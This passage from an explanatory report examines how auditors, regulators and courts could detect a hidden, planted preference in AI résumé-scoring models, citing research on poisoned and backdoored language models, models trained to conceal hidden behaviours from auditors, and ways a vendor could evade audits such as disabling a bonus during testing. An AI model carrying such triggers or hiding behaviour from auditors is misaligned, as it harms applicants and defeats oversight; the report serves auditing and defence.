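Checking the training data worked better. The researchers made three more versions of the middle-sized model, with planted conversations making up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the training data. They took 100 random conversations from each dataset and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was. Among the conversations with the top rating, five of seven were planted in the 12.5% dataset, three of five in the 6.25% dataset and one of three in the 3.125% dataset. These samples are very small, and one out of three is compatible with almost any true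 rate. The random samples should also contain about twelve, six and three planted conversations, so the top rating probably missed at least half of them. But a single suspicious example could be enough to start an investigation.

It is unclear how far these results apply to résumé scoring. Finding a trigger in a scoring model may be easier, because an auditor can change one line thousands of times and compare the scores, without having to get the model to reveal anything. The loyalty was also a complicated behaviour. When the researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter model a simple trigger consisting of one fixed sentence, it responded every time. A bonus for a club's exact name is closer to that trigger than to the loyalty.

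Checking the training data could be much harder, though. The planted conversations encouraged political violence, which would alarm any reader, but a training example that gives an astronomy club member a high score looks ordinary.

### What black-box tests can't find

Some hidden preferences cannot be found by any method that relies on querying the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, illustrate this with a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company plants a backdoor and then sells applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee approval, such as a slightly different loan amount.

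"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get the output they want by slightly changing almost any input. Without the key, a tester with realistic computing power can't find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, even if the tester can query both. The proof assumes that standard cryptography is secure and that the tester can only query the models, not inspect them. For two fairly simple training methods, the paper also proves that inspecting the weights doesn't help, but this result doesn't cover large language models in general.

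The theorem shows that a clean black-box audit can't rule out every backdoor. Some triggers can still be detected, such as a club's name, which anyone can type into a résumé. Deletion tests on real applications may also work. If a beneficiary has already applied using the secret key, the auditor has an input that random searching would not have produced, and may notice that a trivial edit changes the result. But the auditor couldn't use that example to learn how to trigger the backdoor in someone else's application.

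Kaneko (2026) later proved, in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, that an investigator can reconstruct the rule behind a trigger if someone planted the preference only through the labels on doctored training examples. The investigator needs the model's weights and as many labelled examples, with and without the trigger, as the attacker used. This works because the investigator can learn the rule by running the same training procedure that taught it to the model. But an auditor who doesn't yet suspect anything has no labelled examples, and the proof doesn't cover a rule that someone wrote into the code.

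It may also be possible to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyze a defence that adds random noise to each input before the model sees it. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the backdoor needs, and an attacker who knows about the defence can design around it. Before sending résumés to the vendor's software, an employer could delete any clubs and hobbies that don't matter for the job. The employer would lose some information about its applicants, but the Orrery Society bonus would stop working even if nobody had discovered it.

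## What auditors can see, and what vendors disclose

Most searches for a hidden trigger require more information than an applicant gets from a rejection email. An auditor may need to submit thousands of test applications, resubmit real ones with a line removed, or read the model's training data. Few people outside the vendor can do any of this, and disclosure laws do little to change that.

### Levels of access

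Anyone can check whether a model favors a suspected club by sending applications to a live vacancy and seeing which ones lead to an interview, but this is slow. If 30% of the test résumés would pass only with the Orrery Society bonus, nine matched pairs give about a 96% chance that the model passes one version and fails the other at least once. But the tester sees the recruiter's decision, not the model's. If the recruiter interviews one in four of those who pass, the test needs about 40 pairs for the same chance, and many employers would notice 80 similar applications.

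A scoring interface returns a number for each application. Employers usually have one, since the vendor's product shows recruiters the scores. Outsiders sometimes get access too, as Privacy International did when it tested two commercial platforms. With scores, an auditor can use ten matched pairs of applications to confirm that a suspected club triggers a preference, and can work through long lists of clubs and combinations. A trial account may still not include a rule that someone added to one employer's settings.

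Decision logs record what the model did with real applications. A good log contains the text the model received, the score, the model version, the settings and the name of anyone who changed them. The employer often holds part of this information and the vendor holds the rest. Deletion tests need real applications, which the logs supply, and can expose a trigger that nobody has guessed. A record of changes to the settings could reveal a typed-in rule without any testing.

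Training data is even harder for auditors to get. The vendor holds the labelled résumés it used for extra training, and the developer holds the much larger body of text behind the language model. If someone planted the bonus by giving high labels to résumés that mention the society, an auditor with the data could find it by counting the labels for each club. Suppose the vendor's data mentions 10,000 clubs, each on five résumés, and 20% of all résumés are labelled "interview". By chance, all five résumés would have that label for about three clubs, so the auditor would have a list of about four, including the Orrery Society. Real data would produce a longer list, because some clubs attract strong applicants, but a person could still check it. Reading a random sample, as Lamerton and Roger did, would rarely work, because a sample of 100 résumés out of 50,000 would include one of the society's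 five only about 1% of the time.

At the deepest level of access, an auditor can see the program code, the scoring instructions and the model's weights. Developers of closed models rarely share the weights, even with vendors that build on those models, but a vendor that starts from an open-weight model has its own copy. Anyone who reads the code should be able to spot a bonus written into it, but a bonus trained into the model is much harder to see in the weights. The weights are still useful because the auditor can run a private copy of the model as often as necessary without showing the vendor which clubs the auditor suspects.

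Deeper access doesn't always include the shallower kinds. A developer with the model's weights can't see an employer's settings page. If the hidden preference is a rule set on that page, the employer's change log is more useful for finding it than full access to the model.

### What deeper access adds

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest comparison of auditing tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

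The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 51.6% to 58.0% with the three best tools, all of which were black-box. In each of these tools, a second model wrote many varied prompts for a technique such as making the audited model continue raw text. Two of the underlying techniques came from an earlier audit by Marks and colleagues (2025) of a model with a hidden objective.

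White-box tools helped less. They did best on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. One tool, which altered a model's internal activity to push it towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. A screening model would probably belong to the harder group, the models trained on examples, because vendors train on labelled examples rather than descriptions of the preferences they want.

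Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. The agent ran the tools too rarely, couldn't separate the signal from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a guess. A skilled human investigator might do better with the same access.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, seem to disagree with these results. In their policy report on protecting advanced models from tampering, they argue that black-box tests are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors, and they recommend combining white-box methods with audits of the training data.

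The two findings are compatible, partly because several *AuditBench* behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while a backdoor can stay inactive until the input contains one exact phrase. The best black-box tools also relied on writing the start of the model's answer or bypassing the chat format, and a résumé-scoring product is unlikely to allow either. An auditor with only a scoring interface therefore has less access than the *AuditBench* agent had.

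The best argument for giving auditors deeper access to a screening model is probably that they could search its code, change logs and labelled résumés. A competent auditor can do this with ordinary software, and it is easier than interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. *AuditBench* gives little reason to expect much from interpretability, and the method Karvonen and Marks used to neutralize race depended on knowing that race was the concept to look for.

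Banerjee and Aarne also want safeguards that don't depend on finding a trigger. Developers would keep signed records of each model version, require more than one person to approve a release, and check regularly that the model in use matches the approved one. They ask the US government to run exercises in which teams try to poison models, write voluntary security standards, set up a centre for sharing threat information, and fund research. They limit their proposals to the most advanced general-purpose models and deliberately exclude smaller systems, but a vendor could still adopt the approval rule at little expense. The rule would make it harder for a lone engineer to add the Orrery bonus unnoticed, though it wouldn't stop a vendor whose managers wanted the bonus.

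### Limits of screening the training data

Filters that remove doctored examples have to be extremely accurate when the dataset is huge. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that a filter catching 99.9% of poisoned text would force an attacker to supply 1,000 times as much, but in a very large model's training data that could still be only about 0.0003% of the total. Filtering works better on a vendor's own, smaller dataset. If five doctored résumés in 50,000 were enough to plant a bonus, the same filter would force the attacker to supply 5,000, and someone should notice doctored résumés amounting to a tenth of the dataset.

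Checking one batch of data at a time can also mislead an auditor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for a list mentioned the name Michael. The trained model never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists from requests without that name, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

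Their explanation is that the name and the task always appeared together in the first batch, so nothing in that batch led the model to connect German with the name. The clean examples supplied the contrast. Clarke and colleagues found similar effects with other kinds of text and in an image classifier, though some were much smaller.

Nobody seems to have tried this with résumé scores. But a vendor might buy a batch of labelled résumés, train a test model on it, find nothing wrong and then create the preference by mixing in its own clean data. Reading the batch wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, since the number lists contained no German. The vendor would need to test the model trained on the full mixture.

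### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* and the rules that followed in 2023 prohibit employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023. Penalties reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

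The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The law takes its categories from the federal workforce reports that the EEOC is ending, so the city may soon need to write its own list.

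The rules set no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with Local Law 144, although it may have given someone grounds for a discrimination claim.

### How the Orrery Society model would do

Because the Orrery Society model gives scores, the audit would use scoring rates, meaning the share of each group that scores above the median. The bonus is even harder to see in these rates than in pass rates, because about half the members would score above the median without it. If the median is 55, a bonus that lifts a man from 60 to 85 doesn't change the scoring rate, even though it takes him from a fail to a pass.

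If 5,000 men and 5,000 women have the same range of scores and the bonus puts every member above the median, the impact ratio is 0.999 with five male members and 0.99 with 50. Calculated from pass rates, the ratio with 50 male members would be 0.96. The ratio would fall to 0.8 with 1,000 male members, or with 313 if it were calculated from pass rates.

The city also lets a vendor pool data from several employers. If the vendor pools 50 employers of equal size, and only one of them has the bonus and the 50 male members, even the ratio based on pass rates is 0.999. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use invented applications, which would almost certainly not mention the society.

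The law requires employers to tell candidates who live in the city which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess, at least ten business days before using it. An accurate notice would have to mention the Orrery Society, but an employer that doesn't know about the bonus can't disclose it.

### How employers and the city have applied the law

Few employers have published an audit. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. *Null Compliance* warns that a missing audit doesn't prove a violation, because the employer may have decided that the law doesn't apply to its tool.

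Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the published audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. As published, 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The researchers also calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, a deliberately extreme assumption. The figure was 28% on the milder assumption that those applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

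About 16% of the reports used invented data, and one audit generated its scores with a random number function, so its results gave no information about the tool. Several employers that used software from the vendor HireVue posted partly identical results, probably from the same pooled analysis, so applicants couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer they were applying to.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls never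 reached the right department.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that an operator told one test caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out Local Law 144 audits, so it has an interest in how the city enforces the law. The city fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. It declined to search proactively for violators or to investigate all the potential violations the comptroller had found.

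Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But even perfect enforcement would only ensure that auditors calculate the required ratios properly, and the Orrery Society model does well on those ratios.

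### Duties elsewhere

Other laws rely less on published statistics and more on notices and records.

| Place | Start date | Main duties that could help an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| California | October 2025 for the civil-rights rules; January 2027 for the privacy rules | Four years of records; notices about automated decisions |
| Colorado | January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it | Documentation for employers; notices to rejected applicants; three years of records |
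| Illinois | January 2026 | Notice that the employer uses AI |
| European Union | Originally August 2026; the European Commission has proposed a delay | Technical documentation, automatic logs and access for authorities |

California's privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law, but they apply only to businesses covered by California's privacy law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Many smaller employers are therefore exempt. The civil-rights rules described earlier are more useful for finding a trigger because they require employers to keep old applications, which an investigator can then test.

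Illinois law also forbids employers from using postcodes as a stand-in for protected traits. That could cover a bonus for applicants from one neighbourhood, but not a bonus for members of a club.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new version drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The remaining duties mostly concern disclosure. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires developers to tell employers about a tool's intended uses, known limitations and the categories of data used to train it. Developers must also report updates likely to materially affect the tool's output, including changes to model parameters and default settings.

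A developer could argue that a bonus affecting five applications in 10,000 isn't material. The developer must keep records that demonstrate compliance, including version numbers and lists of changes, for at least three years. These records could show when someone altered the model. But the law doesn't clearly require the developer to keep the old model itself, so an auditor may not be able to test it.

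Applicants get less information. Within 30 days of a rejection that the tool materially influenced, the employer must explain the tool's role and how to request its name, version and developer and the types of personal data used. If those types were listed as "education and activities", nobody could infer that the model favors members of the Orrery Society. Members who are hired get no notice, because they weren't rejected. Rejected applicants can also ask for a human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and they can't sue under the law's disclosure provisions, which only the attorney general enforces.

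The start date isn't certain either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it. The attorney general's office published draft rules in October and said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that this promise isn't binding and asks for at least another 12 months (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026).

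Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October 2026 Connecticut employers have not been able to defend a discrimination claim by saying that software made the decision. From October 2027, they will have to disclose a tool's purpose, trade name and data categories.

The EU's AI Act has the most extensive requirements on paper. It treats recruitment and admissions software as high-risk, so providers must document it, build in automatic logging and protect it against data poisoning. Unlike the American laws, it also gives someone outside the company access to material that might reveal a hidden rule, because national authorities can ask for the training data, and for the source code if documents and tests aren't enough. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties to December 2027 at the latest, so vendors may not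 have to comply yet.

### Testing without permission

Researchers who can't get a vendor's cooperation can still apply for jobs under invented names. Job sites commonly forbid false profiles and automated access in their terms of service. They may also ask for a phone number or proof of identity, which makes thousands of fake applicants expensive to create. If a site also limits applications to 50 a day, submitting the 20,000 versions needed to test 50 people's schools and clubs would take 400 days, and by then the vendor may have changed the model. Testers also see only one employer's configuration at a time, so finding no hidden preference there is only weak evidence about other employers.

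Researchers in the United States feared that breaking a website's terms of service could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers who wanted to test hiring websites with fictitious job seekers and vacancies challenged the law. In 2020, a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., held that violating a public website's terms isn't a crime under the act, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer faced the threat of prosecution.

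The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but a year later the Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who had taken money to search a database. The Court held that people don't violate the act by misusing information they are entitled to access. It left open whether a contract can set the limits of access or only a technical barrier can. Neither decision stops a company from closing the accounts or suing for breach of contract.

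A tester who finds discrimination may not be able to sue over it, because federal courts require a plaintiff to have suffered an injury. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a Black tester sue over false information about available apartments, since the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information. Title VII has no equivalent provision. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected a suit by employment testers in 1994 (*Fair Employment Council v. BMC Marketing*), but another in Chicago allowed testers to sue in 2000 (*Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services*), reasoning that discrimination injures people even if they don't want the job.

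In both employment cases, real people had applied. If the applicant is only a name on an invented résumé, it's hard to say who was injured. A tester who proved that the Orrery Society bonus existed would still have to connect it with a protected trait. The results might be more useful to a regulator, a journalist or a rejected applicant who needs a reason to sue.

### Are vendors right to keep their models secret?

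The best reason for not publishing a scoring method is probably that applicants could game it, but that doesn't justify withholding it from an inspector who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Some applicants already hide text in their résumés, and a published list of criteria would help people imitate strong candidates. If a vendor revealed that the Orrery Society was worth 25 points, hundreds of applicants might join it in name only.

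Vendors can also have real trade secrets. A rival could copy scoring instructions in an afternoon, and stolen weights could be worth a lot of money, though the bonus itself has no obvious value to an honest competitor. To limit leaks, the inspector can work on the vendor's own computers and publish only the findings. Some risk remains, so it makes sense to start with logs and code and ask for weights only if those are inconclusive.

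Privacy is harder to deal with, because real applications contain names, work histories and sometimes health information. The usual remedy is to remove details that could identify someone, including rare ones. A careful privacy team would remove the name of a club with five members, and if that club is the trigger, the inspector would never see it. The inspector therefore needs access to the original text, under supervision and with a ban on taking copies.

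Some secrecy also helps the auditor. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their data filters confidential, because an attacker who knows how a filter works can design around it. Auditors have a similar reason to keep their list of test clubs confidential. If the vendor sees the list in advance, someone could switch off the bonus during the audit.

Confidential inspection therefore answers most of the vendors' objections, but the public has to trust the inspector. An auditor that depends on the vendor for future work has a reason not to look too hard. New York's rules bar auditors with a financial interest in the vendor or employer, though a company can still choose and pay its auditor. The vendor might also hand over a copy of the model without the hidden preference. The inspector could check for this by scoring a few hundred recent applications on the copy, including some that mention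 small clubs, and comparing the scores with those from the employer's live system.

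## What courts let plaintiffs obtain

A court can order a vendor to hand over material that the vendor could refuse to show an inspector. In discovery, a plaintiff can demand change logs, old model versions and labelled résumés, which American disclosure laws don't entitle applicants to see. How much the plaintiff gets depends on whether the material is relevant, how hard it is to produce, who controls it and whether a lawyer's involvement protects it from disclosure. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, has produced the most detailed rulings so far on how these rules apply to screening software, and the most important of those rulings favoured the vendor.

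### Discovery rules and the evidence for a trigger

In federal court, a party can obtain any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler's 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Northern District of California) lists the proportionality factors, which include the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's existing access to the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. The party requesting the material must first show that it is relevant and proportional.

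Relevance depends on what the plaintiff claims. An applicant who says a model discriminated against her in October can ask for the version used that month. She would find it harder to get versions from three years earlier, unless she needs them to show when someone added a rule. If she claims age bias, the vendor can object that questions about astronomy clubs are irrelevant. A lawsuit about one kind of bias could therefore last for years without anyone requesting the records that would reveal a bonus for the Orrery Society.

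Proportionality matters most for scoring logs and applicant files. A log of 10,000 scores is a small spreadsheet, but the 10,000 full applications contain private information that someone has to review, so a judge might order a random sample of them instead. A sample is reasonable for comparing men with women, but it can easily miss a rare trigger. If five of the 10,000 applicants mention the society, a sample of 500 has about a 77% chance of including none of them. The plaintiff would do better to ask for everyone's scores and recruiters' ratings, and then for the full files of the roughly 190 applicants whom the model scored far above the recruiter's rating.

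A company has to produce only documents in its "possession, custody, or control". A vendor may store an employer's applicant files on its servers without legally controlling them. The plaintiff then has to subpoena the employer, and a court can cancel the subpoena if it imposes an undue burden, according to a ruling published by FindLaw.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. It can cover test results, as *Mobley* shows, but it doesn't cover facts. If a vendor's lawyer discovers that the model adds 25 points for the society, her report may be privileged, but the plaintiff can still prove the 25 points by running a separate test.

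Protective orders limit who can see sensitive evidence and what they can do with it. According to the ruling published by FindLaw, a company seeking one must show that public disclosure would cause a "particularized harm". A typical order for source code or model weights lets the plaintiff's expert work on a secure computer with no internet connection and forbids using the material outside the case. An expert who found the Orrery bonus under such an order might not be allowed to warn the vendor's other customers.

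### How *Mobley* reached discovery

Many employers use Workday's software to handle job applications. In *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, Dayton's BIN 1340 writes that the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who said people submitted more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024. Employers made more than 27 million job offers through it that year.

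Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and got none of them. Some rejections came within hours. His résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black college. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but in July 2024 she let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers decide whom to reject.

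In May 2025, Judge Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* in the Northern District of California let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. More than 15,000 have done so. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that preliminary certification is the first of two steps. After discovery, the defendant usually asks the court to break up the group, and the judge then examines the evidence more strictly.

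The case covers three features. Candidate Skills Match compares an applicant's skills with the job. The other two, Spotlight and Fetch, came with HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Spotlight rates how well an application fits the job's requirements, and Fetch suggests people for open positions. PPC Land reports that Judge Lin included the HiredScore features over Workday's objection and left the differences between the algorithms for the second step.

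Two later rulings helped the plaintiffs. In June 2026, Judge Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Under that law, a vendor can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, even if the employer is not. This could matter greatly if a vendor's engineer planted a trigger without the employer's knowledge. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Workday failed to get permission to appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law.

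The June ruling also allowed a disability claim that describes something similar to a trigger. One plaintiff alleges that hiring algorithms can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave or "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery", and reject people for them. But these signs are probably much more common than membership of a five-person club, and nobody alleges that Workday planted a preference.

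### A slow start

In May 2025, Mobley's lawyers asked for demographic data on the people in the records Workday had used to evaluate its models for bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and Judge Beeler accepted that. It is unclear how anyone checked the models for demographic gaps without that data. Judge Beeler asked for further arguments about Workday's audit documents and its customers' applicant data. She didn't rule on requests about how Workday had developed its products, because the two sides disagreed about whether they had discussed those requests.

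The plaintiffs' lawyers never filed those further arguments. Judge Lin criticized the lawyers in the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), issued two days before the plaintiffs' motion for a class action was due. Workday had given them a list of its customers in October 2025, but by mid-January they had sent no subpoenas. They had also apparently gone months without downloading whole volumes of documents. The judge wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". The plaintiffs blamed Workday for producing documents late and incompletely, and Workday agreed that it was still producing them.

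The law therefore doesn't explain every gap in the *Mobley* evidence. A faster legal team might have obtained more from employers, who were an obvious source early on. Seyfarth's *Andy Scroggins Discusses Workday Dispute Signaling Shift in AI Bias Litigation* (2025) notes that Workday had suggested subpoenaing them.

### The order of 29 May 2026

The plaintiffs tried again in April 2026. They asked for Workday's bias-testing data, code and results, its customers' applicant data, and the workforce records that Workday keeps for the government. Judge Beeler's order, filed on 29 May, gave them only the workforce records.

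The judge first rejected Workday's argument that the bias-testing material was irrelevant. Favro writes in *AI Governance* that the judge found the tests had "probative value" for a disparate-impact claim even if they were "not the best evidence". But according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she protected the tests as privileged because Workday had shown that its lawyers selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice rather than business, and that it had not submitted the data to a regulator.

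The plaintiffs had argued that code and data are facts, and that a company can't make them privileged by putting a lawyer in charge. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, the judge answered with *Suboh v. BellSouth*, a 2004 case from Georgia. Under *Suboh*, the raw data behind a statistical analysis isn't privileged, but a lawyer's choices about what to include and how to analyze it can reveal her legal thinking. Workday claimed privilege over those choices, not over raw applicant data.

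That distinction makes sense for a lawyer's analysis, but it is harder to defend for the results. A table of pass rates by race may reveal little about a lawyer's thinking. Other judges may draw the line differently. Favro contrasts *Mobley* with two earlier cases in which courts refused to protect AI-related material. In one, a criminal defendant had produced 31 documents with the chatbot Claude. In the other, a company involved in copyright litigation against OpenAI had recorded prompts and outputs in a spreadsheet, which the court treated as a business document.

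The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Judge Beeler disagreed, because mentioning that the tests exist isn't the same as relying on them in court. Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, warns that a company using good test results as a defence will probably have to produce the data behind them. The firm also advises keeping legal testing separate from the routine audits that regulators require.

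If vendors follow that advice, a lawyer might use matched résumés to test the effect of mentioning the Orrery Society, find a 25-point gap and keep the result confidential. The vendor could then remove the bonus, and rejected applicants would never learn of it. Privilege has a benefit, because a company that had to give its opponents every bad result might stop testing. But the plaintiff then needs access to the model so that she can repeat the test herself.

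Judge Beeler asked whether Workday had a legal right to obtain its customers' data on demand. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) reports that under Workday's standard contract, each customer "owns all right, title and interest" in its content. The contract allows Workday to disclose the data if the law requires it, and the plaintiffs argued that a court order would meet that condition. The judge held that this permission wasn't enough to give Workday control of the data.

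Workday said the data belonged to the employers, but according to Maatman and colleagues, some employers had answered subpoenas by telling the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Judge Beeler encouraged everyone to work it out together. An employer can't easily argue that the plaintiffs should go to Workday if its own contract says that it owns the data, but a plaintiff may have to dispute this with hundreds of employers, each of which can object in its local court.

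Workday did have to produce its EEO-1 reports, which count employees by race and sex, and documents it keeps as a federal contractor. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so the judge considered these records relevant to whether it knew about possible disparities. Judge Lin later struck out a new claim against Workday as a direct employer, but the records remained relevant to the claim that it acted as an agent. On 24 June, she upheld the discovery order as "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law".

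That standard is deferential, and the order doesn't bind other judges. But lawyers will cite it often, because few courts have considered privilege over AI bias tests in such detail.

For triggered favoritism, the plaintiffs' requests matter as much as the ruling. They mainly asked for demographic data, bias tests and applicant records for comparing groups. Even the full set of bias tests would probably not have revealed the Orrery bonus. The customers' files could have revealed it, but only if an expert had looked for unusually high scores.

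### Whether Workday produced the data behind its audits

Accounts of the case differ on whether Workday had to produce the historical data underlying its bias audits. A summary of Silva Blanco, Medeiros and Ross (2026), in *Behind the Privilege Shield*, states that it did, while the analyses stayed privileged. Maatman and colleagues, Houston Harbaugh and Favro mention no such production and describe an order that denied the request for bias-testing data altogether.

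Both versions could be partly right. Workday didn't claim privilege over raw applicant data, so it may have produced some records separately. The plaintiffs also asked the court to restore names to applicant data, which suggests they already had some data without names. Judge Beeler considered that request moot because the plaintiffs had said they didn't need names. On the other hand, the plaintiffs complained that Workday had failed to keep its audit data from 2023 and 2024.

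The plaintiffs probably have some data on individual applicants, but there is no good evidence that it is the data Workday used in its audits. For someone looking for a trigger, it matters more whether the data includes the text of the applications, because a table of scores, races and sexes can't show, for example, who belonged to an astronomy club.

### The dispute over group claims

On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to let the case proceed as a class action. According to Dayton's BIN 1340, they allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, so that it learns to prefer people who resemble current employees. Workday disputes this. If the allegation is true, a model could accidentally learn to prefer members of a club that many current employees belong to, though a club with only a few members would probably have too little influence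 on the training.

Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, one opposing the class action and the other asking the court to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) summarizes them. These are Workday's arguments, and the court hasn't ruled on them:

- Two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data. Each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
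- For the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined, "there is no evidence" that the features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.
- The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age, because the data from discovery doesn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.
- People's declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't.

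The second argument is a serious problem for the plaintiffs if the figures are right, because fewer than one in five of the employers in those declarations had enabled a challenged feature. The fourth is much weaker. Applicants received only about one job offer for every 13 applications in 2024, so most people will report rejection or silence wherever they apply, even if one employer's software is biased.

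The age data is missing partly because Workday prevailed in May and didn't have to produce the employers' files. Those files may show when applicants graduated or, for those hired, their date of birth. The plaintiffs could have pursued the employers earlier, so it seems fair to hold some of the gap against the plaintiffs, but the gap isn't evidence that the tools treat older people equally.

Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, people could still sue individually, as Mills notes, but few could afford an expert. A nationwide class would be a poor fit for a trigger that someone typed into one employer's settings. A suit against that employer would avoid much of the argument over control, because the employer owns its applicants' files and can see its own settings.

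### Secret code in other courts

Courts have considered, in other fields, what happens when an important decision depends on secret software. Three American cases are often relevant, but none binds a court in a private hiring case.

*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) is the closest case to hiring. The district used scores from a private company's software to decide which teachers to dismiss. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so the teachers couldn't check whether their scores were correct. A federal court in Texas let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial, and the case later settled. The court said the right remedy would be for the district to stop using the scores, and the company could keep its method secret. The Constitution's guarantee of fair procedure applies only to government employers, and job applicants, unlike the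 teachers, usually have no legal claim to the job.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure of a program's code under a suitable protective order. Prosecutors in a murder case had relied on the program, TrueAllele, to analyze mixed DNA samples, and the defence wanted to examine its roughly 170,000 lines of code. The developer had offered an inspection under strict conditions, with a $1 million penalty for leaks. The court told judges to consider whether expert evidence supports the request, how specific the request is and how to protect the company's property. Those questions are useful in a hiring case too, but the ruling concerns a criminal defendant's right to challenge scientific evidence.

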